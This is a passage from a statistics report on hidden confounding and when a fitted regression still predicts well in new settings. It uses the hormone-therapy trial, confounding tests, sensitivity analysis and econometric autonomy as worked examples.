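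The Women's Health Initiative had already begun a trial to test this. It randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a combined estrogen and progestin pill or a placebo. Its monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years because the risks exceeded the benefits. The first full report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), gives a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease, meaning that the event rate was 29 percent higher on the pill than on placebo. The pill group had about 70 more coronary events and 80 more strokes per 100,000 women a year. The forecast had the wrong sign, although it was for younger women than those in the trial.

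*Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports the trial's final results. By then, 188 women on hormones and 147 on placebo had developed coronary disease. The hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year and 1.24 overall. After correction for the repeated interim analyses, the confidence interval for the overall ratio was 0.97 to 1.60. So the trial ruled out a reduction in coronary risk of a third or more in women like these, but its evidence of harm was weaker.

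The trial corresponds to the randomised row of the tuition table. Because chance decides who takes the pill, taking it is unrelated to a woman's other characteristics, so the trial measures f. If f was the same for the nurses, the gap between 0.64 and 1.24 is due to confounding, and users' unmeasured advantages must have roughly halved their coronary risk. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* offers some support for this. It suggests that ideas about youth and femininity strongly influence who chooses hormones, and that unmeasured influences on health may be associated with those ideas. It also cites a study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status brought the observational results close to those of the trials.

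The stroke results make it harder to believe that the difference arose simply because users were healthier. The stroke ratio for combined therapy was 1.45 in the nurses' data and 1.41 in the trial. If users' better general health had been enough to halve their heart attacks, it should have lowered their strokes too, and the two studies would have disagreed about strokes as well. A hidden confounder could still explain the coronary gap, but it would have to affect coronary risk much more than stroke risk.

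### The timing explanation and the reanalyses

The main rival explanation is that the trial and the observational studies measured different effects. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most of them started treatment long after menopause. Women in the observational studies tended to start sooner. According to the timing hypothesis, estrogen protects arteries that are still healthy and may do harm once disease has set in. The hypothesis began with experiments on monkeys. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* reports that estrogen cut coronary artery disease by 50 to 70 percent when researchers started it as soon as they had removed the ovaries, but gave no benefit when they waited the equivalent of many human years.

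If this is right, the derivation at the start of this section fails at its first assumption. The effect of the pill depends on time since menopause, so f is the same in both environments only if the covariates include that time. If they don't, even a fit without confounding could fail when someone applies it to older women.

The trial data give this some support but do not settle it. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (2007) combined the trial with a companion trial of estrogen alone. The hazard ratio for coronary disease was 0.76 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.10 for those ten to nineteen years past it and 1.28 for those twenty or more years past it. The confidence interval for the first group ran from 0.50 to 1.16, and the trend across groups did not meet the researchers' own criterion for statistical significance. A later trial,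 KEEPS, gave hormones to recently menopausal women for four years. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that KEEPS found no significant difference in its measures of artery disease, although the women were healthy and developed little disease in either group.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), whose team included several of the original investigators, reanalyzed the nurses' records in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. They arranged the records as a sequence of imitation trials, each comparing eligible women who started combined therapy with eligible women who did not, regardless of what either group did later. The hazard ratio was now 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others.

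The same cohort that had given an estimate of 0.64 now showed roughly no effect, with early harm. The original analysis had compared current users with women who had never used hormones, and recorded hormone use only at the start of each two-year period. A woman who began the pills and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire was not counted as a current user, so most of the women who were counted had already got through the risky first months without one. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes this kind of mismatch between a study and a trial as a commonly cited reason for the discrepancy.

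Hernán and colleagues conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the gap between the two studies. That leaves less for hidden confounding to explain than the first comparison suggested, but the intervals are wide (0.92 to 2.20 for the first two years), so hidden confounding may still explain some of the gap.

Researchers also reanalysed the trial to estimate the effect of taking the pills continuously, since about four in ten women in each group had stopped. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) gives their hazard ratios as 2.36 for the first two years and 1.69 for the first eight. For women within ten years of menopause, the ratios over the same periods were 1.29 and 0.64 (interval 0.21 to 1.99). Any protection in this group would have appeared only after about six years. Although the pills were assigned at random,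 the women decided whether to keep taking them, so hidden confounding can enter here as well. The analysis may not have fully adjusted for differences between women who continued and those who stopped.

### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

American policy has moved towards the timing explanation. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began removing the warnings about cardiovascular disease from the most prominent part of the drugs' labels, and it has since approved new labels for six products. Officials noted that starting treatment within ten years of menopause, or before age 60, may reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease. *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, a note on the decision by the law firm Manatt, points out that none of the studies cited in support was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial.

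In a newer long-term study, presented in November 2026, hormone therapy did not raise the risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death in women aged 45 to 59 (Swain, 2026, *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*). VCU Health's *Hormone therapy use for hot flashes and night sweats*, from September 2026, even links use around the time of menopause to lower cardiovascular risk. This link is open to the same doubt as the similar one once seen in the nurses' data, because women who take hormones for their symptoms may differ from those who do not.

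In October 2026 a leading organisation of American obstetricians and gynaecologists recommended hormone therapy for many women with common menopausal symptoms, as CBS News reported in *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms*. Treating hot flashes is different from preventing heart disease. It is still unclear whether early treatment also protects the heart, because the randomised evidence for this comes mainly from subgroups too small to exclude either a benefit or no effect.

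## Checking whether a fit is confounded and whether the confounding shifts

Most analysts can't wait for a trial like the Women's Health Initiative, so they have to look for confounding in the data they already have. No check on those data can prove that confounding is absent, but several can give evidence that it is present, and some can show whether it changes from place to place.

### Fitting each environment separately

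The easiest check is to fit the same regression in every environment and compare the slopes. In three school systems where the effect of family background on scores, k, is 2, 1 and −2, the slopes for tuition are 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33. The gap between the first two slopes has a standard error of about 0.13 with 100 children in each system, so it is probably real, but it could easily be due to chance with only 25 children in each.

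If the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, a line fitted in one system will lose accuracy in another. Confounding is one possible reason, and the table gives four others, each with an example that involves no confounding.

| Explanation | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect really differs | One system has better tutors, so a unit of tuition adds 1.67 points there and 1.33 elsewhere | What the tuition consists of, and negative controls (below) |
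| f is curved | If f(x) = 2x − x²/4, the fitted slope is 2 where average tuition is 0, and 1 where it is 2 | Whether fitted curves agree over the hours that both systems have |
| Errors in recording X | The true slope is 1. Recording errors with variance 1 reduce it to 0.75, and errors with variance 3 to 0.5 | A sample of children whose hours someone measures again |
| Selection | One system keeps scores only for children who pass, which flattens its slope | Which cases are missing |

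When estimates differ between environments, the hardest explanation to rule out is that the true effect itself differs. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) point out in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* that differing estimates reveal confounding only if the true effect is the same everywhere, which they consider unrealistic in many settings.

Equal slopes are weak evidence that a fit is sound. Ten school systems with k = 2 would all give a slope of 1.67 and be wrong by the same amount. In the nurses' study of hormone therapy, narrower samples gave almost the same result as the full one, as they would if they shared a bias. Comparing slopes also misses a shift in the average of the hidden confounder. If every family becomes one unit better off, the slope stays at 1.67 but the whole line rises by 1.33 points, so the analyst should compare the lines' heights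 as well.

### Holding out whole environments

The next check directly measures prediction error in a new environment. The analyst fits the model on all environments but one, predicts outcomes in the one left out, and repeats this for each environment in turn.

Suppose the three school systems contribute equal numbers of children. A line fitted to all of them has a slope of 1.11 and a mean squared error of 3.96 on randomly held-out children. If the analyst instead holds out one whole system at a time, the error is 5.75 for the system with k = 2, 2 for k = 1 and 7.75 for k = −2, an average of 5.17. This average is a better estimate of the error in a fourth system, provided that system differs from these three about as much as they differ from each other.

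The two kinds of validation can also rank models differently. Suppose the analyst has learned from the lottery that the structural slope is 1. A line with that slope has an average error of 4 over the three systems. The pooled line does slightly better under random splitting, with an error of 3.96, but the structural slope does clearly better when whole systems are held out.

This check works whatever the reason for the differences, but it tests only the kinds of shift that are already in the data. If all three systems had k = 2, every held-out error would be 3.67, but the same line would have an error of 9 in a fourth system with k = −2. Three systems also provide only three trials, however many children each one contains.

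### Negative controls

To find out whether confounding causes the differences, an analyst can look for an association that only a common cause could produce. Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, describe two kinds of variable for this test. A negative control outcome is a variable the covariate cannot affect, like 2004 turnout in the earlier example of phone calls made in 2006. A negative control exposure is a variable that cannot affect the outcome.

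In the tuition example, an entrance test taken before any tuition began could be the negative control outcome. Piano lessons could be the negative control exposure if they have no effect on scores. Suppose the entrance score and the hours of piano each equal family background, H, plus independent noise of variance 1. The analyst regresses the entrance score on tuition, then regresses the later score on both tuition and piano lessons.

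| School system | Slope of score on tuition | Slope of entrance test on tuition | Coefficient on piano lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| k = 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| k = 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| k = −2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.8 |
| Better tutors, and H affects neither tuition nor score | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last systems have the same tuition slope but different control results. Each control detects a different part of the confounding. The entrance test detects the link between family background and tuition, so it gives a false alarm at k = 0, where background has no separate effect on the score. The coefficient on piano lessons reflects the effect of background on the score. Here it is always 0.4k, so it changes with the confounding from system to system. This coefficient would give a false alarm if background affected scores but not tuition. Finding both associations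 is much better evidence of confounding than finding either alone.

A negative control works only if it shares the hidden causes that confound the main relationship. Cobzaru and colleagues discuss a study of how right heart catheterization, a procedure for monitoring the heart, affects survival in intensive care. The original analysis adjusted for 71 patient characteristics. Later researchers added physiological measurements from early in the stay as negative controls, because these came before the procedure and did not influence treatment or survival. But doctors whose training led them to favour catheterization may also have favoured other treatments that affect survival. Their training is unrelated to a patient's early measurements, so these controls would not detect this confounding. A control can also suggest confounding where there is none. If piano lessons improve concentration, for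 example, they will be associated with higher scores even without confounding.

### Tests that compare environments

An analyst with an instrument can use the Hausman test, which compares the least squares slope with one estimated from the instrument. Karlsson and Krijthe's 2022 test needs no instrument, but it needs many environments and the strong assumption that the mechanisms behind the data vary independently. For example, knowing how a school system allocates tuition must give no information about its families' backgrounds or how its children's scores arise.

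One check uses two children from the same system, chosen at random from many systems. Once we know the first child's hours of tuition, the second child's hours help to predict the first child's score only if there is hidden confounding. They usually do help in that case, because they are a clue to how well-off families in that system are, which affects the first child's score. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, this dependence exists if and only if there is hidden confounding. If there are measured confounders, the analyst holds both children's values of them fixed.

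To run the test, the analyst draws one pair from every environment and applies a standard test of conditional independence to the pairs. Each run uses only as many pairs as there are environments, so the analyst repeats the test with new pairs and combines the p-values.

In simulations, the paired test detected confounding more often when the confounding was stronger and when there were more environments. Its false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5 percent. A simpler test, which checks whether outcomes at a given treatment differ between environments, gave more false alarms as other influences on the outcome varied more. The researchers also used records of American twin births, with states as environments and with simulated treatments and outcomes. The paired test again detected confounding more often when the bias was larger. With one confounder left unmeasured, however, the test detected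 it less often when they adjusted for four others than when they adjusted for two.

The test would find nothing in the three school systems above, although their slopes differ widely. The systems differ only in k, so hours of tuition have the same distribution in each, and another child's hours carry no information about the system. The test needs environments that differ in how they allocate the covariate or in the distribution of the hidden confounder.

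The test can also miss confounding when those changes do occur. Karlsson and Krijthe give a linear example in which the dependence cancels exactly. In the tuition example, this happens if average family background rises by a third of a unit for each extra unit of average tuition across systems, as it does across children within one system. The second child's hours then provide no information beyond the first child's. False alarms arise when mechanisms vary together, for example if the systems that hand out more free tuition also hire better teachers. A positive result may therefore mean confounding, dependent mechanisms or both.

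*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) replaces the pairs with fitted coefficients. The analyst fits one model for the treatment and one for the outcome in each environment, then tests whether their coefficients vary together. In the tuition example, raising average family background by one unit raises average tuition by one unit and the fitted score line by 1.33 points. Among systems that differ in this way, those with higher average tuition therefore have higher lines. Without confounding, and with independent mechanisms, average tuition would not help predict the line's height.

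The newer test detected confounding more often than the older one, both on the twin data and in simulations with varying numbers of environments. Its weakness is that the analyst must choose the right form for both models. When the researchers fitted straight lines to data from a quadratic model, the false alarm rate rose above 5 percent. More flexible models removed the false alarms but made the test less able to detect real confounding. The newer test needs the same kinds of change between environments as the older one, so it would also miss a shift in k alone.

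### A test for a single environment

*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a test that needs only one environment. The analyst fits the outcome twice by kernel regression, which builds curves out of basic shapes. The first fit weights all cases equally, and the second gives more weight to cases whose covariates are far from zero. If the coefficients of the two fits differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst concludes that there is a hidden confounder.

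In the earlier example, the S-shaped curve came entirely from confounding. Weighting each child by x² reduces the slope of a straight-line fit from 2.5 to 2, which shows that the straight-line model is wrong. But the slope would change in the same way if tuition really had an S-shaped effect and there were no confounding.

More flexible shapes do not solve this. If they can follow the S, both fits approach E[Y|X], which is the best prediction at each value of X regardless of its weight. The gap between the fits then disappears, but the confounding remains. The test therefore works only when the available shapes can represent the true effect but not the bias. Chen and colleagues need this condition for their theorem that the two sets of coefficients match if and only if there is no hidden confounder. If hours and scores have a joint normal distribution, E[Y|X] is a straight line and no weighting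 can reveal the bias of 0.67.

On the twin data, the test gave no false alarms when there was no confounding, and it detected confounding more than 95 percent of the time once the strength reached 1 on the researchers' scale. At a strength of 0.25, it did no better than guessing. Confounding had to be stronger for the test to detect it with a Gaussian kernel than with a polynomial one, perhaps because the Gaussian kernel can fit a wider range of curves. Chen and colleagues note that the test cannot measure how strong the confounding is.

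### Sensitivity analysis

A confounded fit can pass all of these checks. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead supposes that a hidden confounder exists and calculates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Karlsson and Krijthe observe that this is always possible, whereas testing an assumption requires data that would reveal its failure.

The omitted-variable formula already allows such a calculation, but its two factors depend on the units of H, and few people can say what one unit of family background is. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the formula using shares of variance, which have no units. Let R²(X) be the share of the variance of X that H explains. Let R²(Y) be the share that H explains of the variance in Y left over after regressing Y on X, which statisticians call a partial R². Then

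size of bias = √[R²(Y) × R²(X)/(1 − R²(X))] × (standard deviation of leftover Y)/(standard deviation of X)

If the regression includes measured covariates, every quantity refers to what remains after adjusting for them.

In the tuition example, H explains 1 of the 3 units of variance in tuition, so R²(X) is 1/3. Tuition alone leaves a variance of 11/3 in the scores, and adding H reduces this to 1, so R²(Y) is 1 − 3/11 = 8/11. The square root is √(8/11 × 1/2) = √(4/11). The ratio of standard deviations is √(11/9), and their product is √(4/9) = 2/3, the bias found earlier.

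The analyst can compute the ratio of standard deviations from the data, but not the two R² values, and so tries a range of values for them. The formula gives the exact bias for a single confounder in a linear regression, and an upper limit on the bias for several confounders together, including ones that act nonlinearly. The term for the covariate grows without limit as R²(X) approaches 1, whereas R²(Y) cannot exceed 1 however strongly H affects the outcome.

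An analyst who knows nothing about R²(Y) can still bound the bias by setting R²(Y) to 1. If the analyst assumes only that family background explains at most a third of the variance in tuition, the bias is at most 0.78. The structural slope then lies between 0.89 and 2.45, a range that contains the true value of 1.

Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single number for routine reporting, the robustness value. It is the share of variance that a confounder would have to explain, both in X and in the leftover Y, to bring the estimate to zero. With f² = R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that X explains, it equals

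½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Tuition explains 25/36 of the variance in scores, so the robustness value is 75 percent. The actual confounder explains 33 percent of the variance in tuition and 73 percent of the variance in scores that tuition leaves unexplained. Both are below 75 percent, so the confounder cannot account for the whole slope. It still accounts for 40 percent of the slope, so a high robustness value gives little assurance about the size of the effect, as opposed to its sign.

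Their main example uses a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. After adjustment for village, gender and other traits, people injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of pro-peace attitudes that runs from 0 to 1. The robustness value was 13.9 percent for reducing this estimate to zero and 7.6 percent for making it statistically insignificant. A confounder that explained all the leftover variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2 percent of the variation in who was injured to reduce the estimate to zero.

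Whether 13.9 percent is reassuring depends on how the injuries came about. Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a general threshold. They argue that 15 percent would be hard to find reassuring in a poorly controlled study where the researchers do not know what determined the treatment. The same value means more when researchers understand that process well.

### Benchmarking against measured covariates

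Comparing a hidden confounder with a measured variable is often easier than guessing its R² values. In Darfur, bombing was crude and attackers knew little about individual villagers, but the militia singled out women for sexual violence. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore argue that, within a village, no hidden trait is likely to have influenced targeting more than gender did. A confounder as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 77 percent of its original value, one twice as strong to 55 percent, and one three times as strong to 32 percent. In the last case, the result might no longer be statistically significant.

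Many earlier researchers made this comparison by plugging a measured covariate's R² values into a sensitivity formula. Cinelli and Hazlett show in a simulation that this can mislead even when the analyst correctly judges how strong the hidden confounder is relative to the covariate. Suppose tuition has no effect on scores, and income and parental ambition are unrelated and equally important for both tuition and scores. The analyst has recorded income but not ambition. Adjusting for income gives a slope of 0.5, which is entirely bias. An analyst who uses income as an informal benchmark would conclude that adjusting for an equally strong hidden confounder would reduce the slope to 0.31, when the correct answer is zero.

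The informal method goes wrong in two places. First, income explains a third of the variance in tuition, but ambition explains half of what income leaves, because there is less left to explain. Second, income appears to explain only 10 percent of the leftover variance in scores, whereas ambition explains 33 percent. The figure for income is too low because, among children with the same tuition, those from richer families tend to have less ambitious parents, which hides part of income's effect. Cinelli and Hazlett's formal bounds correct both problems. In *sensemakr*, a guide to the accompanying software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett show how to compute them from ordinary regression results.

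The formal method still leaves difficult judgements to the analyst. It assumes that the hidden confounder is unrelated to the measured covariates, or else applies only to the part they do not explain. Few people have a clear idea of how strong ambition is after removing everything that goes with income. A weak benchmark covariate also makes any result look robust, as Cinelli and Hazlett warn. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, a 2026 study of a software release, measured covariates such as total device use were rarely strongly associated with both treatment and outcome. This limits the likely bias only if the hidden causes resemble the measured ones.

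*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) offers a different sensitivity analysis and applies it to two kinds of outcome in one study. The results for people's behaviour were robust, but whether the results for their questionnaire answers counted as robust depended more on the cutoff the reader chose. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still lists how to use expert knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem.

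### Machine learning fits and new environments

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the bias formula to flexible models, including those fit by machine learning. The bias is again a measurable scale multiplied by the confounder's strength in the outcome and in the treatment, but it is now also multiplied by the correlation between the errors that omitting the confounder causes in the two. This correlation can be zero even for a very strong confounder. If X = H² and Y = X + H, with H standard normal, H accounts for all the variation in X and all the leftover variation in Y. But H² and H are uncorrelated, so a straight-line fit of Y on X still gives the correct slope of 1.

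For a treatment that people either get or don't, the treatment strength depends on how much more precisely the analyst could predict who gets it by knowing H, averaged over the population. Many older methods require a limit on how far H could change any individual's odds of treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that this assumption is stronger than the calculation needs, because a few extreme cases can make the individual limit infinite while the average stays small. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the approach to treatments that whole groups receive together, and *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) adapts it to nonlinear models with instruments.

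A limit on the bias also limits how much extra prediction error a slope can have in a new environment. Suppose the analyst accepts that the bias in the tuition slope is at most 0.78 in either direction, in both the old school system and the new one, and that the variance of tuition stays at 3. The structural slope adds at most 0.78² × 3 = 1.8 to the lowest error a straight line could have in the new system. The old fit can add up to four times as much, 7.3, because the bias might have the opposite sign in the new system. If the analyst is sure the bias will keep its sign, the limit for the old fit is also 1.8.

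Trial results need a similar check before anyone applies them to a new population, since an unmeasured trait may change the treatment's effect and be more common there. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) adapts the robustness value to this case. The analyst treats each measured trait in turn as if it were unmeasured, then calculates the share of the variation in trial membership that it explains and the share of the variation in the treatment's effect. If the product of these two shares is below the robustness value for every measured trait, only an unmeasured trait stronger than all of them could overturn the conclusion.

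## Choosing between the best fit and the structural function

An analyst who suspects that a fit is confounded has to decide whether to replace it with the structural function. Causal relationships often stay the same when circumstances change, which is the usual reason for replacing the fit, but this does not always make the structural function the better predictor.

### The stability argument

The argument runs as follows:

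1. The outcome comes from one mechanism, Y = f(X) + e, in which f describes what the covariate contributes.
2. The conditional expectation mixes this mechanism with others. It equals f(X) + E[e|X], and the last term depends on how the covariate arises, on who has how much of the hidden confounder, and on how strongly the confounder affects the outcome.
3. A new environment changes some of these other mechanisms and leaves f alone.
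4. Therefore E[Y|X] will usually change, and f will not.

It doesn't follow that f will predict better in the new environment, though people often conclude this. Suppose the school system in the tuition example abolishes its lottery and changes nothing else. The variance of tuition falls from 3 to 2, so the slope of the best line rises from 1.67 to 2. The structural slope is still 1, as the argument predicts. But the old fit now has a mean squared error of 3.22, compared with 5 for the structural slope, because the best line has moved further from f.

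### Autonomy

Economists worked out the stability argument in the 1930s and 1940s under the name "autonomy". Jan Tinbergen had fitted a system of equations to business cycle data for the League of Nations. Ragnar Frisch responded in a 1938 memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. He thought Tinbergen's work was perhaps the most important advance in its field for years. But he denied that it tested any theory of the business cycle, because Tinbergen had assumed that curves fitted to data are the same kind of thing as the relations in a theory.

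In *A Case Study in Realism*, Cartwright quotes Frisch's description of the most autonomous features of a system as those that "could be maintained unaltered while other features of the structure were ...". A fitted equation may instead describe only a "routine of change", which predicts correctly as long as the variables keep moving together as they did in the past.

Haavelmo, Frisch's student, developed the idea in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. He used the example of a car on a flat, dry road. Tests could establish a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed, and a driver could rely on it. But the relation may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous because they describe parts of the mechanism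 whatever happens in the other parts.

Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of the structures that the economy might realistically have. He called a relation confluent if it results from combining several others, and it can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines. E[Y|X] is confluent. The slope of 1.67 combines the effect of tuition on scores, the lottery, the way families buy tuition and the effect of family background, and a change in any of these can alter it.

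One of Haavelmo's examples shows how a confluent relation can mislead. In a model based on Knut Wicksell's theory of interest, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit. A higher interest rate encourages saving and discourages borrowing, so it slows the rise in prices. Suppose banks, to avoid running short of cash, raise the rate whenever lending exceeds deposits. The interest rate and the price level then rise together, and an equation linking them fits perfectly while this policy lasts. Anyone who used the equation to choose an interest rate would expect a higher rate to raise prices, when it would do the opposite.

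Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns changes that might happen, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. A confluent relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs it. Someone who only wants predictions needs persistence, and autonomy is useful to them only if changes that would break the confluent relation are likely.

Later econometricians kept the idea and refined the term. A speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* suggested that a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, may link the past to the future under a new economic regime. According to *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, Tjalling Koopmans called a relation autonomous if one could move it from one model to another. An analyst who applies f from one school system to the next relies on this kind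 of autonomy.

### When the structural function itself changes

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas challenged the premise that f stays fixed. He argued that even if economists knew the true structure of the economy before a policy change, the change would alter that structure. The equations of an economic model describe people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect.

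His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppliers who see their own price rise can't tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up. They therefore produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

output = normal output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and the data show a stable line relating output to inflation, with slope s. Suppose s is 0.5 and the government permanently raises inflation from 2 to 6 percent. The line predicts that output will be 2 percent higher, but the gain is zero once people expect 6 percent inflation.

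This failure can happen without any confounding in the old data. Expected inflation was constant there, so it could not bias the slope, and a check for confounding would correctly have found none. The effect of inflation on output changed because it depended on expected inflation, which then changed. A relation that includes expected inflation holds for longer, but it can still fail. Lucas shows that s itself shrinks when the general price level becomes more volatile, because suppliers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

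Tax credits for investment raise the same problem. Firms have more reason to invest at once if they expect a credit to disappear soon. Lucas calculates that the immediate effect is then about seven times as large as when firms expect the credit to last, assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year. So an analyst cannot estimate the effect of a credit once and reuse that estimate.

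Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his time forecast well over short periods. But forecasters kept refitting them, mostly ignored data from before 1947, and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors all went the same way. These habits help a model keep up with drifting coefficients, so a good forecasting record is no evidence that the model can predict the effects of a new policy.

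Besides changes in expectations, f can change because a factor left out of it starts to vary. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would respond if the factor varied, from its factual influence in a particular dataset. Analysts drop a factor that hardly varied because its influence isn't visible in the data, and the simpler equation fits well until the factor does vary. If every tutor in the old school system was a trained teacher, analysts cannot tell from the data whether training matters, and f may be quite different in a system that employs students as tutors. Time since menopause is another such factor if the timing hypothesis about hormone therapy is right.

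We can therefore know that X causes Y without knowing whether its effect is constant. As Cartwright points out, pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, but only while the parts of the engine are arranged in a certain way.

### What evidence supports a constant f

Observational data from one environment can't show which relations are autonomous. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, states the modern version of autonomy as an assumption that the mechanisms in a system do not inform or influence each other, so that manipulating X leaves the mechanism producing Y unchanged. He notes that this assumption, like other causal assumptions, rests on expert judgement. Haavelmo had similarly thought that no formal method could pick out the autonomous relations, and he called finding them an art that depends on factual knowledge.

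Cartwright contrasts economists who wanted a complete theory behind every structural equation with David Hendry and his colleagues, who accept more piecemeal evidence but still expect a claim of autonomy to hold up under argument and testing. Engle, Hendry and Richard call a causal variable super-exogenous if its equation stays stable when other things change, so that a policymaker can rely on the equation.

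The most direct evidence that f is constant comes from past changes in how X arose. The analyst checks whether the effect of X, estimated without confounding, stayed the same across those changes. Suppose several school systems run tuition lotteries in which winners get two more units of tuition than losers. If f has a slope of 1, winners score two points higher on average, whatever the effect of family background, k. A two-point gap in every system is therefore evidence that f is constant. The naive slopes cannot provide this evidence because they vary with k.

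Such evidence covers only the kinds of change that have occurred. Ten lotteries in systems with trained tutors provide little evidence about student tutors. The evidence is also weaker where people adjust their behaviour to the policy. Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they understand the new policy as a rule, and that nobody could forecast the effects of a series of unannounced decisions.

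### Predicting the effect of setting X

The structural function is the right target for predicting what happens when someone changes X. Moving everyone from x to x′ changes the average outcome by f(x′) − f(x). The naive fit gives this difference plus b(x′) − b(x), the change in the confounding bias. The average of e cancels out when one average outcome is subtracted from the other, so the structural prediction holds whether families in the new environment are richer or poorer, as long as f is the same there.

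Prediction error is no guide to this choice. Suppose a unit of tuition is worth its cost only if it raises scores by at least 1.3 points. The naive fit has a slope of 1.67, so a school system relying on it would buy the tuition. The true gain is one point, so the system would pay more than the tuition is worth, even though the naive fit predicts its scores better than the structural function does.

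Forecasting each child's score after a policy change can require both functions. Suppose the system gives every child three extra units of tuition on top of what the family already gets. Only the original tuition carries information about family background, so the best forecast uses the fitted slope of 1.67 for the original units and the structural slope of 1 for the extra ones. Its mean squared error is 3.67, compared with 7.67 for applying the old fit to the new total and 5 for applying the structural slope to it.

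### Worst-case results for changes in X

When nobody knows exactly how the new environment will differ, one option is to list the possible changes and choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk, meaning its largest expected squared error under any change on the list. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when this predictor is the structural function. They consider changes to X, or to outside variables that affect X, and hold the equation for Y and the distribution of H fixed.

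Their first result is that f has the smallest possible worst-case risk if the list includes at least one change that makes X independent of H. The error of f is always e, so its mean squared error is the same for every change on the list (5 in the tuition example). Under a change that makes X independent of H, X carries no information about e, so any other predictor's mean squared error equals that of f plus the predictor's average squared distance from f. No predictor can therefore have a lower worst-case risk than f.

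If X may vary without limit in a linear model, the error of every slope except the structural one grows without limit, as with the growing allowance earlier, so f is the only solution. With several covariates, every combination of them must be able to vary without limit.

Neither condition holds if the changes to X are moderate and leave its link with H intact. Suppose the school system will replace the lottery with the same allowance for every child, somewhere between −1.8 and 1.8 units. Minimising the worst-case error over this range gives a slope of 1.38, which lies between the naive and structural slopes. The table compares the mean squared errors of all three slopes.

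| Second school system | Slope 1.67 | Slope 1.38 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance of 0 | 3.22 | 3.76 | 5 |
| Fixed allowance of 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.24 | 5 |
| Fixed allowance of 5 | 14.33 | 7.41 | 5 |
| X randomised with its variance kept | 6.33 | 5.44 | 5 |

Within the range, the intermediate slope clearly beats f, but it does worse than f if the allowance turns out to be 5 or if an official assigns tuition at random. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor chosen for one set of changes has a worst-case error no higher than f's over any part of that set, but can do worse than f if the real changes fall outside the set. Anchor regression estimates intermediate slopes of this kind.

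Christiansen and colleagues add two warnings. First, if someone starts to allocate X directly according to H, in a way that never happened before, the analyst may not be able to tell from the old data how strong the new link will be. They construct a case in which any slope except the structural one could then be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Second, if X takes values in the new environment that never occurred in the old data, knowing f over the old range is not enough, and the analyst needs an assumption about how the curve continues.

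### When the confounder's effect on the outcome changes

These theorems do not cover a change in k, the effect of family background on scores, because changing k changes the equation for Y. The tuition calculation in this part was done for this report and does not come from Christiansen and colleagues.

Take a line with slope 1 + c, so that c is 0 for the structural slope and 0.67 for the naive one. If tuition arises as before, the mean squared error of the line is

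1 + k² + 3c² − 2ck

For any line, the error is a U-shaped function of k, so it is always largest at one end of the range of k. This makes it easy to find the slope with the smallest worst-case error.

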